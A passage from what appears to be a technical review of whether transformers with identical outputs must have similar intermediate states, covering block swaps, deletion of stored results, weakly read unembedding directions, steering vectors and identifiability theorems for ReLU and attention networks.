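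For some models even the perpendicular column is too optimistic, because the average r understates the changes in the last layers. A layer that turns the state by 90 degrees must write an update at least as long as the state it receives. If the last layers of Pythia-410m and the Qwen2.5 models turn the state that far, the remainder is as long as the state even with only one layer remaining, and the bound gives no information about any state before the last. The OPT models don't have this large final turn, so for them the bound may be informative at least one layer further back.

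## Networks with the same outputs and different intermediate states

When the remainder after a layer is longer than the state, the additive bound doesn't restrict the directions of two models' states. To show that these directions can actually differ when the outputs are equal, we need example pairs of networks, which are easy to build.

### Swapping two blocks

Suppose the residual stream at some position starts as (x, 0, 0), where x depends on the token. One feed-forward block reads the first coordinate and writes x² into the second. Another reads the first coordinate and writes |x| into the third. Neither block uses what the other wrote, so a model can run them in either order.

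| x | Middle state, x² first | Middle state, \|x\| first | Last state, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 4, 0) | (−2, 0, 2) | (−2, 4, 2) |
| −1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 4, 2) |

No matrix turns the first set of middle states into the second. Such a matrix would have to produce |x| as ax + bx² for some numbers a and b. The rows for 1 and −1 require a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 4 instead of 2 when x is 2. With a constant shift added, the map could match these four rows, but it would still fail at x = 0.

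The difference would barely show in a linear fit, however. If x takes the values ±1, ±2 and ±3 equally often, x² predicts |x| with an R² of 0.98. Other functions separate the two models much better. For example, if the second block writes 1 when x is ±1 or ±3 and −2 when x is ±2, the R² for that coordinate falls to 0.02.

Normalization complicates the swap because it rescales the state each block reads by a factor that depends on what earlier blocks wrote. We can avoid this problem by pairing every quantity with a second coordinate that keeps the pair's length fixed. For example, the block that writes x² can instead write (x², √(100 − x⁴)), which always has length 10. If the starting vector and both updates have fixed lengths and occupy separate coordinates, normalization multiplies every text's state by the same number, and the next block's weights can be scaled to cancel it.

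Csordás and colleagues cite work by Lad and colleagues in which swapping neighbouring layers of trained models did little damage, except at the start and end of the model. This fits their own finding that layers in the second half depend only weakly on each other. But a swap that does little damage can still change the outputs. Swapping two independent layers changes only the state between them, so a long run of layers would have to be independent for many states to differ.

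### Storing a result and deleting it

A block can also write a result that a later block uses and then removes. Suppose the output depends on whether the number of commas so far is even, and no text has more than three commas. The first coordinate of the stream is always 1. Early blocks store information about the commas in the second coordinate. A later block then writes the answer into the third coordinate (1 for even, 0 for odd) and sets the second to 0.

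The first model stores the number of commas. The second encodes no commas as 2, one as 0, two as 3 and three as 1.

| Commas | Middle state, first model | Middle state, second model | Later update, first model | Later update, second model | Last state, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
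| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, −3, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, −3, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

If the four counts are equally common, the two stored values have zero correlation, so regression, CCA and CKA all give a score of 0, and a Procrustes fit gives the worst possible distance. A linear probe for the number of commas would be perfect in the first model and useless in the second, even though both models store the number. Normalization does not prevent this, because the four middle states in each model point in different directions and a wide enough feed-forward block can still distinguish them.

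The identifiability theorem does not apply to this example as it stands. The second coordinate is zero in every last state, so the final embeddings do not span the space and the diversity condition fails. In a real model, another block would probably reuse the coordinate to write something the output needs. The final embeddings could then satisfy the condition, but the theorem would still not determine which code the model had used earlier.

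Some experimental architectures make deletion easier. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes Deep Delta Learning, in which each layer can rewrite part of the stream instead of only adding to it. It uses the same ability in a "scratch" stream, separate from a protected accumulator.

### What it costs to undo a recoding

Both examples are special cases of a general construction. Given any model, any block l and any invertible map φ, one can insert two blocks after l. The first adds φ(h_l) − h_l, which changes the state from h_l to φ(h_l). The second adds h_l − φ(h_l), which restores h_l. The rest of the model and its outputs stay the same.

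The new blocks must be able to compute these updates. A feed-forward block with enough hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but each block's input depends only on the state's direction. So φ must map any two states that the rest of the model needs to distinguish to vectors that differ in direction. It must also use the same number of coordinates, which leaves little room to store extra quantities if the stream already uses all of them.

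If the number of blocks is fixed, the existing blocks have to recode and decode the state. If the next block is a feed-forward block, its single hidden layer has to decode the state and perform its original computation at the same time, which generally takes more neurons. An attention block is more restrictive because its queries, keys and values are linear functions of the normalized state. Its weights can compensate for a linear recoding, apart from the change of scale in the normalization, but usually not for a nonlinear one.

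Even a linear recoding takes extra neurons to undo. If it turns h_l into A h_l, some later block has to add (I − A)h_l, because the skip connection carries the recoded state forward. With GELU, two neurons with opposite input weights can pass a number through unchanged, since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. Restoring r dimensions therefore takes 2r neurons. Restoring all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small takes 1,536, half of a feed-forward block. This is exact only if the state vectors have the same length for every text, because they are normalized before entering the block.

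An ordinary transformer with spare neurons can thus imitate the matrix that Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert into the skip connections. The update that undoes the recoding must also be as long as the distance between φ(h_l) and h_l. Where updates are short compared with the state, as in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a large recoding would take several layers to undo.

These requirements do not rule out recodings, but some recodings can be ruled out by results about the whole function that a fixed architecture computes, or about later layers that nearly preserve distances.

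### Deep linear networks

We know every possible solution for two-layer networks with no nonlinearity, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The first matrix turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W_1 x, and the second turns h into the output W_2 W_1 x. The output depends only on the product W_2 W_1, so replacing W_1 by Q W_1 and W_2 by W_2 Q^(−1), for any invertible matrix Q, changes each hidden vector from h to Q h but leaves the output the same.

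Hidden layers with equal outputs can differ by more than an invertible matrix, because a network can store information that it never uses. Suppose the inputs x_1 and x_2 are uncorrelated and the correct output is x_1. One network might have the hidden vector (x_1, 0) and another (x_1, 5x_2), with both reading their output from the first coordinate. Regression predicts the first network's hidden vectors perfectly from the second's, but in the other direction its R² is only 0.04 if the two inputs have equal variance.

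Braun and colleagues give a formula for all solutions that minimize squared error on the training data. The input directions that the task needs can enter the hidden layer through any matrix of full column rank. Irrelevant directions can also enter almost arbitrarily, as long as the second layer can cancel any interference they cause. This leaves enough freedom that they could arrange the hidden vectors for one task in the shape of an elephant.

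In solutions that minimize the sum of the squared weights, the hidden vectors are unique up to a rotation or reflection. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can multiply its input by 4 using the weights (1, 4), (2, 2) or (4, 1), whose squares sum to 17, 8 and 17. Only (2, 2) and (−2, −2) reach the minimum of 8. Minimizing the size of the hidden vectors together with the squared second-layer weights also gives a unique solution up to rotation, but generally a different one.

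Noise in the weights favours the second kind of minimum. If we add small independent errors to both weights in the one-neuron example and set the input to 1, the output's variance is approximately proportional to the same sums of squares, so the balanced network is the most robust. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the extra error depends only on the product W_2 W_1, which many different hidden layers share. Braun and colleagues show that low error on new data does not determine the hidden layer either.

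Researchers also changed the hidden activations of nonlinear networks without changing their classifications. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class, though its exact outputs could change. In a separate test, they changed the hidden layer while keeping the outputs exactly the same, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on later layers or by splitting one neuron into two identical ones. Most of these altered networks were more sensitive to weight noise than the originals.

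These results help explain why trained models might have more similar intermediate states than their outputs require. Csordás and colleagues note that developers train most language models with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. The analogy is only partial, because transformers have skip connections, normalization and nonlinear blocks, and ordinary training does not reach the exact minimum that the theorem assumes.

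### Do trained models delete what they wrote?

Most evidence from trained language models concerns the internals of one model at a time. It can show that models do the kinds of things the constructions require, but not that two models with equal outputs do them differently.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early example of deletion, in a language model with four layers and 512 coordinates. The paper uses the ratio a·b / ‖b‖² to measure how much of a component's output b remains in a later state a. For instance, if b is (4, 0) and a is (1, 3), the ratio is 0.25, so a quarter of b remains.

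For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. To check that these six heads were responding to the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input the six heads copy from. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. This is good evidence of deletion, but the experiments cover only one head in one small model and do not show what the model used the output for before deleting it.

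In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for deletion in 12 larger models by comparing the direction each feed-forward neuron reads with the direction it writes. Elhage and colleagues had linked deletion to neurons whose two directions are nearly opposite. These neurons appeared mostly in the last layers, while neurons that reinforce what they detect were common in the early and middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and more than 80% of these belonged to one reinforcing type.

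This seems to contradict the finding by Csordás and colleagues that updates in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B point against the state, but the two studies measured different things. Gerstner and Schütze looked only at neurons' weights, which do not show how often or how strongly each neuron fires. Csordás and colleagues measured the combined output of attention and feed-forward blocks on real text. A layer can also remove one feature while writing another, and they point out that their measure does not detect the new one.

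A neuron whose weights suggest deletion may behave differently in context. Gerstner and Schütze describe one in OLMo-7B that usually removes a direction associated with the word "again" but reinforces it when the word is a plausible continuation. Deletion late in a model may often correct the prediction rather than remove stored results.

The largest known case of temporary storage involves the first token of a text, whose state vectors are unusually long. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this length to one or two early blocks that write enormous values into a few coordinates. Other blocks near the end of the model write almost exactly the opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the values and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

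The stored vector contains very little information about the text, because after normalization it is nearly the same for every token that has it. Sun and colleagues compare it to a fixed parameter of the model. Its values help some attention heads put their excess attention on the first token. The case therefore shows that models write very large vectors and later cancel them, but not that they store intermediate results this way.

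Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models under different settings, which gives some direct evidence of how much models' intermediate states can vary. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Setting | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Pre-norm, different Adam setting (β₂ = 0.9) | 10.1 | 2,832 |
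| Extra normalization after each block, only queries and keys normalized before it | 10.0 | 92 |
| Element-wise function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |

The largest activations differ by a factor of about 40 between models that predict almost equally well. But these models also have different architectures, and models with equal perplexity can produce different outputs. The models in the first two rows share an architecture, and their largest activations differ by only about a quarter.

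### Information that the unembedding barely reads

A model can keep a result in directions that have little effect on the logits instead of deleting it. One can find these directions with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding, which ranks directions by how strongly they affect the logits. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) called the weakest 5% of directions "dark" and showed that some attention heads and feed-forward blocks in LLaMa2 13B have weights suited to writing to them.

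*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, also 2024) describes one use for such directions. The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero at around the 755th of its 768 directions, close to the 757 dimensions that Carlini and colleagues found in the model's logits. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into these few directions. These neurons change the output by lengthening the state, so that the final normalization shrinks the state's other components.

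For example, suppose the unembedding uses only the first two of three coordinates. RMSNorm turns the state (2, 1, 0) into about (1.55, 0.77, 0) and the state (2, 1, 2) into about (1.15, 0.58, 1.15). The second state's logits are a quarter smaller, so the token probabilities are more even, but their ranking is the same.

The normalized state always has squared length 3 here, so its first two coordinates determine the size of the unread third coordinate but not its sign. With a dozen unread directions, the outputs would determine the length of the normalized state's component in the space they span, but not that component's direction.

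Later work suggests that these weakly read directions do more than adjust confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which break a model's states into many simpler features. Some of the features that were active on a large share of tokens lay in these directions. Removing these features showed that some regulate how spread out the predictions are, but others do not.

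In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use dark directions to process context. They gave two models sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which language models normally learn to copy. Then, over four consecutive layers, they swapped the dark part of each state with the dark part of the state at the same position in another sequence. They left the first token alone because its role was already known.

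In Qwen3-8B, this swap reduced copying accuracy almost to zero when the first of the four layers was anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. The control swapped a part of the state that the unembedding reads with medium strength, chosen to do the same damage to predictions on ordinary text, and it left copying largely intact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

In a second experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues gave the model passages that contradict well-known facts and measured how often it preferred the answer in the passage. This time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of each text in layers 20 to 23. The last row shows results from a test of factual knowledge without a passage.

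| Test | Model | Unchanged | Control shuffled | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the passage (NQ-Swap) | Qwen3-8B | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Prefers the passage (NQ-Swap) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Knows facts about cities | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 83% | 99% |

Disturbing the dark directions changes Qwen3-8B's outputs, even though they make up only 205 of about 4,100 coordinates. This is strong evidence that the model stores information there that later layers need. The logit lens would miss most of this information. A model with similar outputs could in principle store it in other directions or encode it differently. The difference between Qwen and Llama is suggestive, although the two models' outputs also differ.

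### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding a steering vector v to a middle state can make a model's answers more formal even if v is not the model's own direction for formality.

The proof uses a linear approximation, in which a matrix K maps a small change in the middle state to the resulting change in the logits. If K v_0 = 0 for some nonzero v_0, then K(v + v_0) = K v, so the changes v and v + v_0 have the same effect on the logits to first order. The same holds for any multiple of v_0, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

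The skip connection carries v_0 forward, so K v_0 can be zero only if later blocks cancel v_0 or if whatever remains of it lies in directions that do not affect the logits. Non-unique steering directions are therefore a sign of the same two mechanisms, deletion and weakly read directions.

The proof needs such a v_0, which may not exist. A vocabulary is much larger than the width of the stream, so K can have full rank, and then only the zero vector satisfies K v_0 = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large models respond only weakly to many directions, which gives approximate equivalence. K also changes from text to text, so a vector that has no effect on one text may affect another.

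Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer, for five traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular unit vector to the steering vector v changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This shows that the models tolerate an extra random component, but not that a different direction would have the same effect, because the new vector still contains all of v.

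They also compared v, the average difference between contrasting prompts, with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that both have little effect would also give similar scores, so interpreting this comparison also requires knowing how far each vector moves the score from its unsteered level.

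Even perpendicular vectors with the same strong effect would not show that a model represents a trait in several ways. If later blocks use only the first coordinate, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have exactly the same effect. A shared component along one direction can explain only a limited number of such vectors, because the squared cosines between that direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors cannot sum to more than 1. For example, at most 11 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with it.

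Trait scores are also a coarse measure of the output. Another version of the paper compares next-token logits, using perpendicular vectors of the same length as v. The most likely token stayed the same in 81% to 96% of cases, but adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 49% to 90% as far as replacing v with a random vector did. These interventions are not equivalent by the standard of the identifiability theorem.

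## Whether the whole function fixes more than the final embeddings do

The pairs of networks with equal outputs and different middle states all had extra blocks, spare neurons, or weights chosen so that one block had exactly no effect on another. Two networks with the same architecture and ordinary weights might not be able to differ in this way. The linear identifiability theorem cannot settle this, because it does not depend on how a network computes f(x). A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the architecture of a network of these neurons is fixed, the function it computes on a continuous range of inputs sometimes determines every hidden layer.

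### Recovering hidden neurons from kinks

The output of a ReLU network is linear in pieces, and it has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Take a network with inputs x_1 and x_2, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

a = max(0, x_1), b = max(0, x_2), c = max(0, a + b − 1).

The output, c, has a kink along the line x_1 = 0 where x_2 is above 1, and another along x_2 = 0 where x_1 is above 1. A third kink follows x_2 = 1 from the left to (0, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 0), and then goes down along x_1 = 1. Barring coincidences among the weights, we can recover the neurons from the output alone.

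1. Three kinks meet at (0, 1). Two of them border the region where the output is zero, so they mark where the last neuron, c, switches off. The remaining one, along x_1 = 0, belongs to the first layer. The same reasoning at (1, 0) assigns x_2 = 0 to the first layer.
2. Crossing x_1 = 0 from left to right raises the slope in the x_1 direction from 0 to 1. This jump gives the product of the weights that lead into a and out of it.
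3. Neuron a must be on to the right of its kink. If it were off there, only b would contribute, and b depends on x_2 alone. But the output there rises with x_1.

Two kinds of change still leave the function the same. We can swap a and b, and we can double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it. For the input (2, 3), the first hidden layer is (2, 3), and an equivalent network could have (3, 2) or (4, 3) instead. These changes allow much less variation than multiplying the layer by an arbitrary matrix would.

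*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) develops this approach, which builds on work by Rolnick and Kording, for networks of any depth. The kinks also carry information about the order of the layers, because a later neuron's kink bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's.

### Which ReLU networks have a unique interior

A network's weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function in the same architecture differ from them only by reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that identifiable weights exist for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Any sufficiently small change to these weights leaves them identifiable.

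Some earlier theorems show only that weights are *identifiable among generic parameters*. Weights are generic if they have no coincidences, such as three kinks crossing at one point or products of weight matrices canceling. Almost all weights are generic, but a network whose weights are identifiable only in this sense could still compute the same function as a network with non-generic weights.

Grillo and Montúfar give an example of what special weights allow. The function min(0, max(x_2 − x_1 + 1, −x_2)) has at least two realizations with two neurons in each hidden layer. If a and b again stand for the first-layer neurons, they are

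- network 1: a = max(0, x_1), b = max(0, x_2), output max(0, a − 2b − 1) − max(0, a − b − 1)
- network 2: a = max(0, x_1 + x_2), b = max(0, x_1 − x_2 − 1), output max(0, (a − 3b − 1)/2) − max(0, (a − b − 1)/2).

| Input | Output of both | First hidden layer, network 1 | First hidden layer, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −3) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
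| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Network 1 gives (1, 0) and (1, −3) the same hidden vector, while network 2 separates them. The reverse holds for the last two inputs. So no map, linear or not, turns either network's hidden layer into the other's. In both networks, the two second-layer neurons have kinks that coincide along a half-line and cancel, a kind of coincidence that does not occur with generic weights.

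Identifiable weights can be common or rare, depending on the layer widths. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, settle this for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. Generic weights fail to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
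- Some second-layer neuron has only positive ones, so it never switches off and acts linearly.
- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while all its other incoming weights and its bias are negative.

The last case matters, for example, if the only second-layer neuron is max(0, a − b − 1), with a = max(0, x_1). This neuron is zero unless a exceeds 1, so we can't tell from the output where a switches on. We could replace a with max(0, x_1 + 1) and the bias −1 with −2 without changing the output. At x_1 = −0.5, the first-layer neuron's value would then be 0.5 instead of 0.

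These conditions depend only on signs, so Gegenfurtner and colleagues can bound the share of weight space that is identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With ten in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, it is between 2% and 61%, because among so many neurons at least one is likely to have all its signs equal. Trained networks may be concentrated in some parts of weight space, so the share of them that is identifiable may differ. For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question.

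### Two identifiable pairs with a non-identifiable composition

If every two successive layers were identifiable as a pair, we might hope to work backwards through a network one pair at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this can fail. A small version of their construction has three hidden layers:

- layer 1: a = max(0, x_1), b = max(0, x_2)
- layer 2: p = max(0, 1 − a − 2b), q = max(0, 1 − 2a − b)
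- layer 3: r = max(0, 4 − p − 2q), s = max(0, 4 − 2p − q).

Layers 1 and 2 pass the sign test. So do layers 2 and 3 when we treat them as a separate network whose inputs a and b can take any value. Large negative values of a and b then make p and q large enough to switch r and s off, which produces visible kinks.

In the full network, though, layer 1 never passes on a negative number. So p and q never exceed 1, r and s never fall below 1, and layer 3 acts as a linear map. Suppose the output is r + s. We can replace r with

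r′ = max(0, 4.4 − 1.2p − 2.1q),

which equals r + 0.1s for every input, and change the output to r′ + 0.9s. The function stays the same, but a third-layer state of (4, 4) becomes (4.4, 4).

Whether the output determines a layer depends on the range of values that all the earlier layers can produce. Someone working backwards from the output would need to know this range before analyzing those earlier layers. But for networks with polynomial activations, checking pairs of layers can be enough.

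A matrix still relates the two versions of layer 3 in this example, so the example rules out matching individual neurons but not linear agreement between states. Grillo and Montúfar use the same mechanism, neurons that never switch off, to show that removing redundant neurons does not guarantee identifiability. They find open sets of networks in which every neuron is necessary but the weights are still not unique.

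### From continuous inputs to tokens

The ReLU theorems compare two networks on every vector in a shared input space. Each language model takes its inputs from its own learned, finite table of token vectors, so two models share no continuous input space. Kinks that fall between the states that actual texts produce do not affect any output.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a network's outputs on a finite set of inputs can determine its whole function. For ReLU networks, no finite set is enough, because three hidden neurons can produce a narrow spike between two tested inputs. But for a family of networks with q weights and smooth, analytic activations such as tanh or SiLU, the outputs on almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs determine the whole function.

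There are enough possible texts to apply this result to a language model. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 200 billion inputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion texts of three tokens. But the theorem requires the input vectors to be fixed before any weights are compared, and a language model's token vectors are themselves weights. Those vectors could also be among the exceptional choices that the theorem excludes. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the function is determined, not the hidden layers.

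Approximate agreement is a more serious problem. Sarangi and colleagues show that if a ReLU network matches another on enough random inputs, the two functions are probably close on average. But their hidden layers need not be close. Small random changes to the weights of networks 1 and 2 in the table above would remove the coincidences and make both networks generic. Their outputs would still nearly agree on any bounded range of inputs, but their first hidden layers would differ about as much as before. A theorem about exact equality therefore does little to rule this out in practice, even if we can assume that training never produces exact coincidences.

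### What final states show about the block below

Khilar analysed what someone could infer about a model's last feed-forward block after recovering the model's final states up to a rotation. In the toy model, the state before the block varies in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The block adds the output of 32 tanh neurons, and the model then normalizes the sum.

The final states spanned 40 dimensions, but in any small neighbourhood they varied in only 7 or 8. Similarly, a circle spans two dimensions but is itself one-dimensional. The local variation in the final states thus shows how many dimensions the earlier state varied in, which the span alone would not. Any smooth, invertible recoding of the earlier state would leave that number unchanged, so it can't be used to identify the earlier state's coordinates.

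Much of the block remains undetermined. Khilar added two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output weights to a block of 32. Both neurons respond to the text, but their contributions cancel, so the outputs stayed the same. An overparametrized model has room for many such pairs. The original 32 neurons' input weights had 2,048 degrees of freedom, of which 1,792 (87.5%) concerned only directions in which the state never varies.

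The second kind of freedom also exists in approximate form. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) shows that when a layer's inputs fill only a low-dimensional subspace, neurons with different weights can compute the same output on all of those inputs. For example, if the second coordinate is always a tenth of the first, a neuron can put a weight of 1 on the first or a weight of 10 on the second, though weight decay would favour the smaller weight. Networks can therefore have many nearly equivalent solutions even if their architecture rules out reordering neurons.

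But neither freedom changes the residual stream, because the cancelling pair adds nothing to it and the undetermined weights only multiply zeros. Khilar's results are therefore a strong limit on recovering weights and individual neurons, but a weaker one on recovering states. Khilar also notes that the 8-dimensional content can be transformed by any invertible matrix. This freedom arises because the analysis uses only the set of final states, and it would mostly disappear if we knew which text produced which state.

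Recoding the states would be harder in this toy model, because its last block could not exactly undo a linear recoding other than a change of overall scale. To do so, the block would have to add a correction that grows with the state, but the output of a fixed set of tanh neurons is bounded. ReLU and GELU neurons have no such limit, so what the final states reveal about earlier ones depends partly on the choice of nonlinearity.

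### Identifying attention heads

Softmax attention has no kinks, but one can still separate its heads by changing the input systematically. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) consider a single attention layer that returns one number at the last position. They merge heads that always assign the same attention scores, since these are indistinguishable, and drop any whose values cancel. They then prove that the outputs on all sequences of three real-valued vectors determine the remaining heads' scores and values, up to the order of the heads. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) had proved this only for heads in mutually orthogonal subspaces.

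To recover the heads, Kim and Kim use sequences that contain one changed vector followed by m copies of another. Head h gives the changed vector an attention weight of r_h/(m + r_h), where r_h depends on the head's scores. Compared with a sequence that contains only the other vector, the output changes by the sum of

c_h r_h/(m + r_h)

over all heads, where c_h depends on the head's values. Suppose one head has r = 1 and c = 2, and another has r = 3 and c = 4. For m from 1 to 4, the output changes by 4, 3.07, 2.5 and 2.11. These four numbers are enough to recover both pairs, because each head's contribution shrinks at its own rate. Further queries establish which results belong to the same head.

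Under suitable conditions, small errors in the outputs lead to at most proportional errors in the recovered heads, but no single constant of proportionality works for all models. This is because when two heads have nearly equal scores, moving some value from one to the other barely changes the output. Kim and Kim extend their method to a one-layer transformer with a ReLU feed-forward block and no biases, under additional conditions.

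These results determine the computation of each head, but not all its weight matrices. Henry (2026) notes in *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* that continuous families of weights produce the same attention map. Softmax removes some of the symmetries that attention has without it, so the two variants need different notions of generic identifiability.

Sarangi and colleagues prove two results for stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks or LayerNorm. The first uses only the final outputs and determines only the overall function. The second determines the function computed up to each layer, but it requires every layer's output on the test inputs, which is what we would want to infer from the final outputs.

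I know of no identifiability theorem for a full transformer with skip connections, normalization, and both attention and MLP blocks. Such a theorem could at best show that the whole function determines the hidden states up to the single rotation that the architecture always allows. It might rule out an exact swap of two blocks for generic weights, since each block would then respond at least slightly to the other's output. But where that response is weak, as it seems to be in the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a swap might still leave the model's outputs nearly unchanged.

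## When later layers nearly preserve distances

Another way to constrain intermediate states is to assume, as Nelson and colleagues do, that the layers between an intermediate state and the output nearly preserve distances. Their theorem then bounds how much two models' intermediate states can differ.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be the map that a model's later layers compute from the state after layer l to the output. Φ is *locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz* if it multiplies the distance between any two sufficiently close states by at most 1 + L and at least 1/(1 + L). L measures distortion, not the number of layers. A map with L = 0 preserves these distances exactly, and a map with L = 1 can at most double or halve them.

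Suppose that two models have identical outputs and that each model's states after layer l fill a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose also that both models' later layers compute smooth maps that satisfy the bound and never send two states to the same output. Then there is a rigid motion U (a rotation or reflection plus a shift) such that

‖h′_l(x) − U(h_l(x))‖ ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

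for essentially every input x. The diameter Δ is the largest distance between two states, and c_D depends only on the number of coordinates D. The proof has five steps.

1. The outputs are equal, so Φ(h_l(x)) = Φ′(h′_l(x)).
2. Φ′ never merges two states, so we can undo it. This gives h′_l(x) = T(h_l(x)), where T applies the first model's later layers and then the inverse of the second model's.
3. Each half of T changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Adding up small steps along the line between two states extends this bound to all distances.
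4. No two states are more than Δ apart, so T changes every distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ. Mathematicians call a map with such a bound a near-isometry.
5. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001), in *Isometric approximation*, proved that a near-isometry on a bounded set lies close to an exact isometry, and every isometry of Euclidean space is a rigid motion.

The square root comes from step 5. For example, if three states are at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the middle one moves up to (0, 0.1), its distances to the other two grow from 1 to 1.005. The best rigid motion shifts all three states up by 0.05, which leaves an error of 0.05 at each, ten times the change in distance. If the middle state moves up by only 0.01, the error is 100 times the change.

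Bending a flat set hardly changes its distances, but bending a set that extends well in every direction changes them more, so the error for such a set can be proportional to the change in distance. For near-isometries of the whole space, *Isometric approximation property of unbounded sets* gives an error of at most √2 times the change, in any dimension. The states of trained language models vary little in some directions, so they are probably closer to the flat case.

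### The assumptions in a transformer

A model with a maximum text length has finitely many texts, so its states are isolated points and do not fill a convex set. A small enough neighbourhood of each state contains no other state, so the local condition holds with L = 0 whatever the later layers do. If the theorem did not assume convexity, it would therefore rule out every nonlinear recoding of the states, including ones that are easy to build.

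We can fix this by requiring the distance bound for every pair of texts instead of only for close states. Step 3 then follows directly, and the proof no longer needs convexity or smoothness. The lower bound also prevents Φ from mapping different states to the same output. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their local condition is difficult to test. The pairwise version is easier to test on a sample of texts, because it only requires measuring distances at layer l and at the output.

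The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so we can apply step 5 to Φ alone. This shows that each model's states at layer l already match its own outputs up to a rigid motion and a bounded error. Two models agree at layer l because both have the geometry of the output they share. The theorem therefore cannot constrain a layer if the model substantially rearranges its representations of texts after it. Zhao and colleagues' small transformers, for example, seem to do this near the output.

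The earlier pairs of networks with equal outputs and different middle states all violate the distance condition. In the comma example, the later update maps counts of 0 and 2 to the same last state, which is impossible for any finite L. In the example with x² and |x|, the model that computes |x| first has middle states for x = 1 and x = 2 that are 1.41 apart and last states that are 3.32 apart, so L is at least 1.35.

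Attention causes a further problem because Φ takes a single vector, while later blocks also read the states at earlier positions. Consider two texts that end with the same sentence and differ only in a name near the beginning, which the model has to repeat next. Before an attention block copies the name to the last position, the states there might be only 0.1 apart. If the final embeddings are 10 apart, L is at least 99.

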